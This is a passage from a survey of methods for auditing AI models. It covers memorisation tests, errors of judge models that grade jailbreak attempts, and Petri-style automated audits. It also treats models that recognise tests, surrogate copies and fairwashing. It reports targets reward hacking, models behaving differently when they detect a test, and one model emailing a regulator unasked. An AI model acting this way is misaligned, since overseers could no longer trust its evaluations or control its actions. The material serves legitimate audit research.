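The threshold also has to suit the size of the training collection. Suppose the similarity between two unrelated pictures has a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding it, and the comparisons are independent. If the auditor compares a generated picture with a million training pictures, the chance of a false match is about 0.1%. With 100 million, it is nearly 10%.

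A person can reject false matches among the flagged pairs, but nobody looks at the pairs that the encoder scored low. If a generator copies a figure from a photograph into a new scene, the encoder may give the two whole images a low similarity score. The measured copying rate could then be low because the encoder missed copies rather than because the generator rarely copies.

### The déjà vu test

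An image encoder can also memorize its own training pictures. Meehan and colleagues developed the déjà vu test in 2023 to measure this. The auditor crops a training picture to leave only the background, passes the crop through the encoder, and guesses the missing object from the labels of pictures for which the encoder produces similar numbers. If the crop shows only water and the auditor correctly guesses "black swan", the encoder may have memorized that picture. But the guess could also be correct without memorization if black swans often appear on water.

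To separate memorization from ordinary correlation, the original test splits the training pictures into two halves and trains an encoder on each. The second encoder was not trained on the pictures in the first half, so it can predict their objects only from general patterns. A picture in the first half counts as memorized if the first encoder leads to the right answer and the second doesn't. The overall déjà vu score is the first encoder's accuracy minus the second's.

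This design requires training a second encoder and gives each one only half the data. It also can't assess a published encoder that has already trained on the full collection. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2024) replaces the second encoder with simpler reference models. One is a ResNet-50 image classifier trained to predict the object directly from the background. It trains on different pictures from the ones under test, so it can't have memorized them.

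The other reference model first lists the things visible in the background, then applies a method called naive Bayes:

$$P(\text{object}\mid\text{background}) \propto P(\text{object})\prod_k P(\text{thing}_k\mid\text{object}).$$

Suppose microwaves and gondolas are equally common in the data, and a stove appears behind 40% of the microwaves but only 1% of the gondolas. An object with a stove behind it is then 40 times as likely to be a microwave as a gondola, so correctly guessing "microwave" from the background is not evidence of memorization.

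For CLIP, the test uses a caption instead of a background to predict which objects are in the matching picture. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the second CLIP model with a text encoder that finds similar captions in a public collection and predicts the objects in their pictures.

### Similar totals but different pictures

The replacements gave overall scores close to those of the original test. ResNet-50 and a second encoder found similar amounts of memorization in two image encoders, VICReg and Barlow Twins. For CLIP, one measure of memorization was 0.06 with a second CLIP model and 0.07 with the text encoder.

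A weak reference still makes an encoder appear to have memorized more than it has. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues gave the naive Bayes reference more background details, its accuracy rose and the déjà vu score fell. If the target's accuracy is 30%, a reference with 20% accuracy gives a score of 10 points, and one with 25% accuracy gives a score of 5.

For individual pictures, the choice of reference matters much more. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared six references, three of them encoders from the original design, and found that they agreed on only about 40% of pictures. The three encoders also disagreed with one another, so the simpler replacements don't explain all of the disagreement.

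Tests with different references can give similar totals even when they identify different pictures as memorized. Suppose the target leads to the right object for 100 training pictures. Two references each get 50 of these right, with 20 in common. Each test then reports the other 50 as memorized, but only 20 pictures appear on both lists.

An auditor can use any of these references to estimate how much an open encoder memorizes, if the auditor knows which pictures the encoder was trained on. The test requires the encoder's numerical output, so it can't be run on a closed vision-language model that returns only text. To identify which pictures were memorized, the auditor should run several references and count only the pictures that all of them get wrong. In the example, that would leave 20 pictures instead of 50.

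## The judge model and the auditing agent

After an attack produces an answer, a judge model usually decides whether the answer is harmful. The judge's mistakes can change the attack success rate even if the attacker, the prompts and the target stay the same. In some audits, another model, the auditing agent, runs the whole test, inventing the scenario and playing everyone in it except the target.

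### How judge errors change a measured rate

A judge's sensitivity and specificity describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (the first section's TPR), and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged (one minus the FPR).

If $\theta$ is the true share of answers that are harmful, the measured rate $p$ is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

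$$p = \theta\cdot\text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)\,(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Suppose two targets each misbehave in 10% of cases, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on both. Its specificity is 0.95 on target A and 0.80 on target B. Adding true and false positives gives a measured rate of 9% + 4.5% = 13.5% for A and 9% + 18% = 27% for B. B's measured rate is twice A's only because the judge wrongly flags more of B's harmless answers, which make up two thirds of the answers it flags for B.

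*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a judge overestimates or underestimates the rate of harmful answers depends on the true rate. The measured rate is too high when few answers are harmful, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when most are harmful. With the judge's error rates on target B, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 67%.

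### Correcting for the errors

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

For A this is 0.085/0.85 and for B it is 0.07/0.70, so both come out at the true 10%.

The auditor has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each target, and the judge grades a very large number of answers. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 10% ± 5 percentage points for A and 10% ± 10 points for B. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because 90% of the answers are harmless. The auditor would therefore do better to label more harmless answers than harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using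 the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The denominator measures how well the judge separates harmful answers from harmless ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often. When it is near 0, a small error in the labelled sample produces a large error in the corrected rate.

The correction doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and reported no failures in one batch. The paper argues that without human labels, such a result can't put any limit on the true failure rate, because a judge that misses every failure would also report zero.

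### One judge, different targets

The correction also requires the judge's error rates on the target being audited. If the auditor had measured them only on A and used them for B, B's corrected rate would be 0.22/0.85, or 26%, almost as wrong as the uncorrected 27%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known. On biology questions, the denominator for one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was actually the more accurate of the two, but most methods showed the opposite:

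| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology |
|---|---|
| Known right answers | +4.8 points |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points (interval −63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 points (interval +5.9 to +23.7) |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Using separate error rates for each target removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the human labels for each target and uses the judge only to adjust their average, so a poor judge affects it less. Its estimate had the right direction but exaggerated Gemma's lead. The errors were much smaller on mathematics questions, where the judges were better.

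*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides similar evidence from safety grading. It tested judges on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The HarmBench judge correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's when the harmful requests had no attack added. In a balanced sample, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the correction's denominator is −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma, and neither is usable. These figures cover only answers that another judge had already flagged, but they show that a judge's accuracy can depend on the target.

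Judge models respond to style as well as content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Model families differ in how they refuse, how many warnings they add, and whether they change the subject instead of refusing. An auditor who validates a judge on one family's answers learns how well it handles that family's style, and has to validate it again before using it on another family.

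Attacks also change the style of answers. The AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama's answers, depending on the attack.

Judge errors may also affect the study of transfer by Angell and colleagues, who used one judge, built on GPT-4o-mini, for 20 models from three families. If the judge makes the same mistakes on models that write alike, those models will seem to share more weaknesses than they do.

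### What a second judge changes

An auditor can check how much a result depends on the judge by grading the same answers with a second judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation methods for eight attacks on three open-weight models. One method, keyword matching, counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. Another uses a Qwen3 model as the judge. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training text, the average success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with Qwen3. Keyword matching probably counted nonsense answers and foreign-language refusals as successes.

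Nguyen and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request. Keyword matching classified at least one answer as a success for every request, and Qwen3 did so for half of them.

Even two language models can differ widely as judges. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), one judge flagged 4.4% of a set of answers and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. Only 0.12% were flagged by both, so the stricter judge passed more than half of the answers that the more lenient one flagged. The two judges must therefore differ in what they count as harmful, as well as in how strict they are.

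These errors accumulate over repeated attempts. For the 20 prompts that were hardest to break, *Escaping Alignment* puts the false-positive rate at about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, an attack that never works still has a 76% chance of being judged successful at least once in 100 attempts.

Some disagreements arise because the judges measure different things. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compared WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content, with a judge built on GPT-5-mini that checks whether the answer completes the harmful task. On attacks that disguise requests by writing them as code or encoding them, WildGuard inflated the apparent success by 41% to 68%. An answer can discuss a dangerous subject without giving the help the attacker asked for, so an auditor has to decide whether such an answer counts as a success before choosing a judge.

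The choice of judge can also change which attack looks best. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared the success rates that multi-turn attacks got from their own judges with their rates when three judges had to agree. The rates fell most for attacks whose own judges gave lenient yes-or-no verdicts, which suggests that part of their apparent advantage came from the grading. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which keeps the most harmful-looking of many answers, looked like the most successful attack but became the least successful after a correction for false positives.

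Requiring several judges to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on answers that every other judge got wrong. Auditors therefore need human labels for a panel as much as for a single judge.

### Do judges favour their own family?

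A judge may recognise answers from its own model family, as Claude perhaps did with its own paraphrases in DE-COP, and grade them more favourably. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that judge models prefer their own outputs. In a safety audit, this preference could make a developer's models look safer if the judge came from the same developer.

Higher scores for a judge's own model family don't prove favouritism, because that family's answers may be better. To tell the difference, the auditor needs a second judge from another family and some independent measure of quality.

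Fiedler's experiment used one judge from the same family as a target and one from a different family, although he didn't design it to test for favouritism. Without correction, the related judge, Gemma 4 31B, underestimated Gemma's lead over Qwen by 16.3 points in biology and 4.1 in mathematics. The other judge, Mistral Large, underestimated it by 17.5 and 4.9. The Gemma judge's estimates were thus about a point more favourable to its own family, a small difference given the uncertainty of several points in each figure. Favouritism may be stronger in safety grading, where the judge has more discretion than on questions with one right answer.

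### Using another model to check the judge

An auditor can keep its judge and have a second model review the judge's work. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Qwen answered MMLU-Pro questions containing a cue that favoured a wrong answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. The reviewer, which was not told to look for bias, then saw the question, the cue, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer.

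The table shows the share of right answers for two cues. The sycophancy cue states the user's opinion to test whether the model simply agrees with it.

| Reviewer | Majority cue, alone | Majority cue, reviewing Qwen | Sycophancy cue, alone | Sycophancy cue, reviewing Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.810 | 0.887 | 0.595 | 0.640 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.625 | 0.690 |
| GLM-5 | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.885 | 0.890 |
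| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.875 | 0.400 | 0.880 | 0.715 |

Without a reviewer, Qwen scored 0.830 with the majority cue and 0.655 with the sycophancy cue.

Kimi-K2.5 was the best model at resisting the majority and expert-endorsement cues when it worked alone, but the worst reviewer for both. Wang and colleagues conclude that resisting a bias and correcting it in another model are different abilities. With the sycophancy cue, however, the models that did well alone mostly did well as reviewers too, and GLM-5 came first in both roles.

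Kimi's score of 0.400 is surprisingly low. Answering alone, Qwen was wrong on 17% of the questions and Kimi on 12.5%. Even if a reviewer always chose the worse of their two answers, it should still be right about 70% of the time. Either Qwen's reasoning led Kimi to new mistakes, or something went wrong in recording the answers. Reading a sample of Kimi's reviews would help show which.

GPT-4o scored 0.640 as sycophancy reviewer, slightly below the 0.655 with no review. The gap is only three questions out of 200 and could easily be chance, but the result does show that adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee an improvement.

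Choosing the reviewer separately for each type of cue, based on a small set of labelled examples, raised the average to 0.884, compared with 0.824 for always using GPT-4o and 0.805 for no review. This method requires knowing which bias is present, and the choice of reviewer may not carry over to other tasks. When the task was to pick the better of two answers, GLM-5 fell behind GPT-4o, which was the best sycophancy reviewer.

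The experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer should come from a different model family from the judge. In the only same-family test, Qwen2.5-72B reviewed the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so both the reviewer and the judge differed from those in the other tests.

### When the judge matters less

The judge's quality can matter little inside an attack loop, where its scores only guide the attacker. In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, swapping the inner judge barely changed the success rate over 25 attempts, even though more capable inner judges agreed better with the final judge. One reason is that the final judge graded every response, so a poor inner judge couldn't discard a successful attack.

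Given this result, an auditor with many attempts can save money on the inner judge. The result doesn't apply to the final judge, which stayed the same throughout. That judge came from HarmBench, like the one that did poorly on Llama's answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

### How Petri runs an audit

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model runs an audit and another grades it. The company has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The audits test for tendencies such as deception, cooperation with harmful requests, and sycophancy.

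A researcher writes a seed instruction describing what to test. The auditor model turns it into a scenario, writes the target's system prompt and plays the user. It also invents software tools for the target and makes up their results. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. The judge model then scores the transcript on several kinds of behaviour.

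The auditor model therefore acts as an attacker and also creates the target's surroundings. If it attacks poorly, it may not provoke misbehaviour that the target is capable of. If the surroundings are unconvincing, the target may realise that the scenario is a test.

The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* shows separate settings for the auditor, target and judge, so a swap test is easy to run. Some studies nevertheless use the same model as auditor and judge. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 in both roles to test versions of GPT-4.1, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both. If a model overlooks some kind of misbehaviour, it may then fail to provoke it as auditor and fail to notice it as judge.

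Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced this risk by using two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three judges from different developers. Each target received 1,086 scores across 181 seed instructions. The report averages these scores, which limits the influence of any one model but doesn't show how much the auditors or judges disagreed.

### Changing the auditor in Petri

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, did report the results separately for each auditor. One of their tests looked for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. They ran 20 audits for each pair of auditor and target. Three judges, all from families that supplied neither an auditor nor a target, scored the transcripts from 1 to 10:

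| Target | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |

Both targets appear to do almost no reward hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol is the auditor, and a moderate amount when Grok 4.5 is. The 95% intervals for the two auditors don't overlap on either target. Grok showed no sign of favoring itself, since switching the auditor to Grok raised Grok's own score more than DeepSeek's.

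When Slater and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a benchmark's abstract and examples of the target's behaviour on that benchmark, Grok's score rose from 1.70 to 6.12, so Sol's earlier low scores didn't come from a lack of ability. The abstract alone produced most of the increase, probably because Sol could infer from it what kind of situation to create. The examples gave no such boost in a second test with a different description of reward hacking.

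Giving the auditors a real codebase to draw on had the opposite effect. The scores with Grok as auditor fell to 1.78 for DeepSeek and 1.32 for Grok, about the same as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A swap test run only with the codebase would have suggested that the choice of auditor didn't matter.

Refusals affected both the auditor and the judge. In a test of whether targets follow harmful instructions, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as the auditor unless it had the codebase. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to judge so often that Slater and colleagues replaced it with the three-judge panel. The panel's judges agreed moderately on behaviour scores, with agreement between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors in a pilot study before the main audit.

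### When the target recognises a test

A target model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. To measure how convincing an audit is, researchers show the target an audit transcript and a real one and ask it which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, and 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. Slater and colleagues reran these scenarios with their own auditors and targets, and had three judges score reward hacking from 1 to 10. The real material lowered the scores in three of four auditor-target pairs. When the same judges graded the same audits with the yes-or-no question from Kissane and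 colleagues, the drop was no longer significant. Whether realism seemed to affect behaviour therefore depended on the scale the judges used.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft each action several times. A copy of the target criticised the drafts and picked the most realistic one. The realism win rate rose for all four targets, from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Scores for concerning behaviour rose on the Claude and Gemini models but fell on GPT-5.5.

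These changes don't show how much the targets had been adjusting their behaviour because they recognised a test. The more realistic audits were also longer and less blunt, so they tested different things. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found clear wrongdoing and couldn't reach anyone in charge, but the realistic audits no longer created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm more often when it was hidden in routine work than when it was announced openly, as in the original audits. Anthropic saw a similar side effect in *Petri 2.0*, where some targets took less initiative after the opportunities for misbehaviour became less obvious. A cleaner test would keep the scenario fixed and change only the clues that it is a test.

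The model that criticised the drafts also affected the audit. With GPT-5.5 as the critic, the audits drifted furthest from their seed instructions. Its comments reflected the purpose of the test 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as the critic largely fixed the drift, but replacing it as the target or as the model that picked the drafts did not. These swaps covered only ten audits per condition. The drift doesn't fully explain GPT-5.5's lower scores, because they also fell in audits that followed their instructions.

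Measuring how often a target recognises a test also depends on a judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels on 65 transcripts, and found that a judge scoring one behaviour at a time matched the human labels better than one scoring them all at once. But at least one judge had already flagged each transcript, so the comparison provides little evidence about cases that every judge missed. The judges could also read all of Sonnet 4.6's reasoning but only some of GPT-5.5's, so they were probably less likely to detect test recognition in GPT-5.5. Its low rate of test recognition may partly reflect reasoning that the judges never saw.

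## A surrogate trained or written to imitate the target

An auditor can also build a model that imitates the target by collecting the target's answers to many inputs and fitting a simpler model to them. The auditor then inspects this surrogate instead of the target. Training a surrogate this way can help attacks transfer, but the aim here is to learn how the target makes its decisions. Auditors usually test a surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely its answers match the target's, but a surrogate with high fidelity can still be wrong about how the target makes its decisions.

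### Copying a risk score

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audited scores used in policing, criminal justice and lending. Their data sets included people's scores, so they didn't need to query the scoring models. They fitted one transparent model to the scores and another of the same type to actual outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. If a factor matters more in the first model than in the second, the score may give it too much weight.

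They first tried the method on scores whose formulas they knew. One of them estimates whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It adds three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. The copy recovered all three weights and gave every other factor a weight of zero.

The method worked less well on COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Every type of copy had a typical error of about two points. Adding 3,000 people to the training data hardly helped, and a statistical test suggested that the data lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses. Missing inputs make conclusions about race unreliable, because a copy may give weight to race only because race is correlated with one of them.

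The form of the copy can also affect an audit's conclusion. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS depended on race, but its analysis assumed that the score changes linearly with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed COMPAS with a nonlinear effect of age and concluded that it does not necessarily depend on race.

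### Matching 98% of cases and missing the flaw

Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 loan applications, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. It approves 60% of the majority but only 40% of the minority, because it wrongly rejects 20 minority applicants. A copy approves those 20 and matches the target on all the others. The copy has 98% fidelity, but it approves 60% of both groups, so an auditor who inspects the copy finds no gap between them.

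A second copy also disagrees with the target on 20 applications and has the same 98% fidelity. All 20 are from the majority, with ten errors in each direction, so the copy shows the correct gap of 20 percentage points.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved the general rule. Let $B$ be the target's decision and $E$ the copy's, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The copy's error on the gap is the difference between its average errors in the two groups:

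$$\text{gap}_E - \text{gap}_B = \overline{(E-B)}_{\text{majority}} - \overline{(E-B)}_{\text{minority}}.$$

For the first copy this is $0 - 0.20$, which cancels the whole gap, and for the second it is zero. Fidelity reflects how many disagreements there are, but does not reflect their direction or which group they affect. If they all fall in one group and go the same way, the error equals the overall share of disagreements divided by that group's share of the cases, here $0.02/0.10 = 0.20$. The same overall share of disagreements can therefore produce a larger error in a smaller group.

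Balagopalan and colleagues also measured fidelity on four real data sets, including one on intensive care patients and one on criminal defendants. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups. Balancing the groups during training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this kind of audit on models whose flaws they knew. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would be doing after six months, using 25 facts about each patient. They then made three flawed versions of each, for a total of 32 models.

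Each flawed version had one of three kinds of flaw:

- It predicted too low a risk for patients with a particular combination of characteristics.
- It reversed the effect of a known risk factor.
- Its predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The first and third kinds changed the log-odds by 1, enough to turn a 50% risk into 27% or 73%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which were flawed. It could send the model data for invented patients and read the predictions, but couldn't inspect the model's internals. It had to write a formula that imitated the model and list the model's problems. A program graded its answers by rules that Liu and Yang fixed in advance.

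They measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target's scores that the copy reproduces. If $f$ is the target's score and $g$ the copy's,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (f-g)^2}{\sum (f-\bar f)^2}.$$

GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a mean $R^2$ of 0.976. A simpler formula of the kind an analyst might fit had 0.959. GPT-6 Astra's were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. The results differed between kinds of target:

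| Kind of target | $R^2$, GPT-6 Astra | $R^2$, analyst's formula | Planted flaws found | Problems reported per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 5 of 6 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 6 of 6 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 6 of 6 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 6 of 6 | 4.1 |

Fidelity did not predict whether the audit would find the flaw. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, yet GPT-6 Astra found all six of their flaws. The only flaw it missed was in a logistic regression, the model type it imitated best. One miss is too few to show how fidelity and detection are related in general, but imperfect copies did not prevent detection here.

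GPT-6 Astra could look for flaws by querying the target directly, without relying on its own formula. The formulas could include only single inputs and pairs of inputs, but it still found both flaws that depended on three conditions at once.

The missed flaw reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in perceiving where things are. It changed the log-odds for 18% of patients by 0.58 on average and was the smallest of the planted reversals. Another flaw affected only 1% of patients but changed their log-odds by 3.85, and all three audits found it. The size of the error for each affected patient may matter more for detection than the number of patients affected.

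The analyst's formulas show how a copy can have a high $R^2$ and still leave out a flaw. They had terms only for individual inputs and two fixed pairs of inputs, so they had none for the eight combinations of characteristics that Liu and Yang used for the first kind of flaw. Two of those flaws were in logistic regressions and affected 7% and 11% of patients, yet the analyst's $R^2$ was at least 0.968 on both models.

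If the target's scores have a variance of 1.5, an error of 1 for 6% of patients lowers $R^2$ by only 0.04. The errors add 0.06 to the average squared error, and $R^2$ falls by that amount divided by the variance, which is $0.06/1.5 = 0.04$.

### False alarms in the clinical test

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of these to fail the check, but 60% did. Most of the failures described something real but too small to pass, usually a minor step in a tree-based model. Others were true for some patients but not on average. The remaining failures, 15% of all checkable reports, described problems that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

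The eight clean models served as null targets, and GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of their 24 audits. Its lists averaged 17.3 problems for the clean models and 10.0 for the flawed ones. When it found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first, but the first problem it listed for a clean model passed the check in only six audits. An auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model is flawed, so it has to check each reported problem with further queries to the target.

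The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find an unexpected kind. A script written to find these three kinds found all 24 flaws. Liu and Yang also tested only one language model as the auditor. Its three audits of each flawed model always agreed on whether they found the flaw, so repeating the audit with the same auditor would not have exposed what it missed, though a swap test might have.

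Even a faithful copy describes only the target, which may be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% held in patients from a later period, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. A faithful copy can also be less accurate than its target. Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that some high-fidelity copies of neural networks predicted outcomes worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data.

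### Accurate scores but the wrong gap

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how many queries a copy needs before it gets the audited quantity right. The target scored online comments for toxicity, and the researchers had deliberately trained it to be less accurate on comments about Black people than on comments about white people. The audited quantity was the difference in AUROC between the two groups, about 0.14. AUROC here measures how well the target separates toxic comments from harmless ones.

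The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to imitate the target's scores. After a few hundred queries, the copy's scores and rankings agreed well with the target's. But its estimate of the gap between groups became accurate only after about 500 to 750 queries. Before that, the estimate often had the right direction but the wrong size. The results were very similar when the copy started from HateBERT, the model the researchers had used to build the target, so a difference in architecture doesn't explain the delay.

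A copy can rank comments well overall and still make different errors in each group. If its AUROC is 0.03 too high for one group and 0.03 too low for the other, its estimate of the AUROC gap between them is off by 0.06, which is over 40% of the true gap.

Hartmann and colleagues therefore designed a method that trains two copies instead of one. Both match all the target's answers so far to within 0.01, but one has the largest gap the method can find and the other has the smallest. The true gap should lie between them. The auditor next queries the comments on which the two copies disagree most. On average, this method needed 144 queries to bring the error below 0.02, while sampling that only kept the groups in proportion needed 5,956.

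The method was less reliable when the target was GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. It still needed only 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for proportional sampling. But the range between the two copies contained the true gap only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the toxicity model. The true gap lay outside the range by about 0.01 on average, which is substantial for a gap of only 0.02 to 0.045. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the lower reliability to the mismatch between BERT and GPT-4.1-mini.

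In a small test, replacing BERT with DistilBERT or RoBERTa made little difference. But all three models are closely related, so the test doesn't show whether a surrogate more like GPT-4.1-mini would give a more reliable range.

### Choosing the copy that looks fair

Many copies can fit the same answers about equally well but differ in how fair they look. A company could exploit this by giving the auditor a flattering copy as an explanation of its model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for such copies. Each copy is a short list of if-then rules, and the program minimises

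$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda\cdot\text{length}.$$

A higher $\beta$ favours copies that look fairer, even if they match the target less well. For a model that predicted income, the program found a copy with 91% fidelity that reduced the apparent gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058.

A larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found copies with less than half the target's unfairness on four data sets. Their fidelity was above 81% on the hardest data set and 96% on the easiest. Fidelity generally stayed high for new people, so testing a copy on them would often fail to expose the manipulation. The study suggested finding the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity copies. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking copy is weak evidence that the target is fair.

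Another answer is to compare fidelity between groups. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) found that the difference in fidelity between groups was significantly larger for manipulated copies than for honest ones. The auditor also needs to compare the direction of the errors. Suppose a copy disagrees with the target on 5% of each group, and those errors are all approvals in one group and all rejections in the other. Its fidelity is 95% for both groups, but its estimate of the gap in approval rates is off by 10 percentage points. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) notes that no method can completely rule out this kind of manipulation.

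An auditor who builds the copy avoids this problem, but the company could still alter the answers it gives during the audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking those answers against a second source of data. On one income data set, the check detected randomly altered answers 80% of the time and shifted scores 57% of the time.

### From risk scores to language models

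Most of these targets took a fixed set of inputs and returned one number, so the auditor could change each input in turn. A language model accepts any text and can write any answer, so no short formula can fully imitate it. An auditor can still copy its behaviour on a narrow task, as Hartmann and colleagues did with GPT-4.1-mini. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) proposes using copies to test specific hypotheses about what a language model has learned.

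The detection rate in the clinical test and the 500 to 750 queries in the fairness audit are therefore poor guides to audits of chatbots. But with any target, a surrogate can agree with the target on average and still be wrong about the quantity being audited, and this matters even more when the audited behaviour is rare. If one in 1,000 of a model's answers is dangerous, a copy that reproduces only the harmless answers matches the model 99.9% of the time but gives no dangerous answers.

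*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studied when an open language model can help explain a closed one. It found that two models can differ in which parts of the input matter, even when they give similar answers or work in similar ways internally. It recommends validating a surrogate on the same kind of analysis the auditor plans to do.

For dangerous requests, that means sending some of them to the target and comparing its answers with the copy's. The target's answers already give a direct estimate of how often it misbehaves. The copy is then useful mainly if it reduces the number of queries, as in the fairness audit, or helps the auditor find possible problems to check on the target.

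## Checks and standards for the auditor's models

An auditor can check a copy of the target by sending both the same questions and comparing the answers. This doesn't work for paraphrasers, reference models, attackers and judges, because they do different jobs from the target. For these models, the auditor can measure how much the audit's result depends on them, and whether they raise false alarms or miss real problems.

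### Swapping in a model from another family

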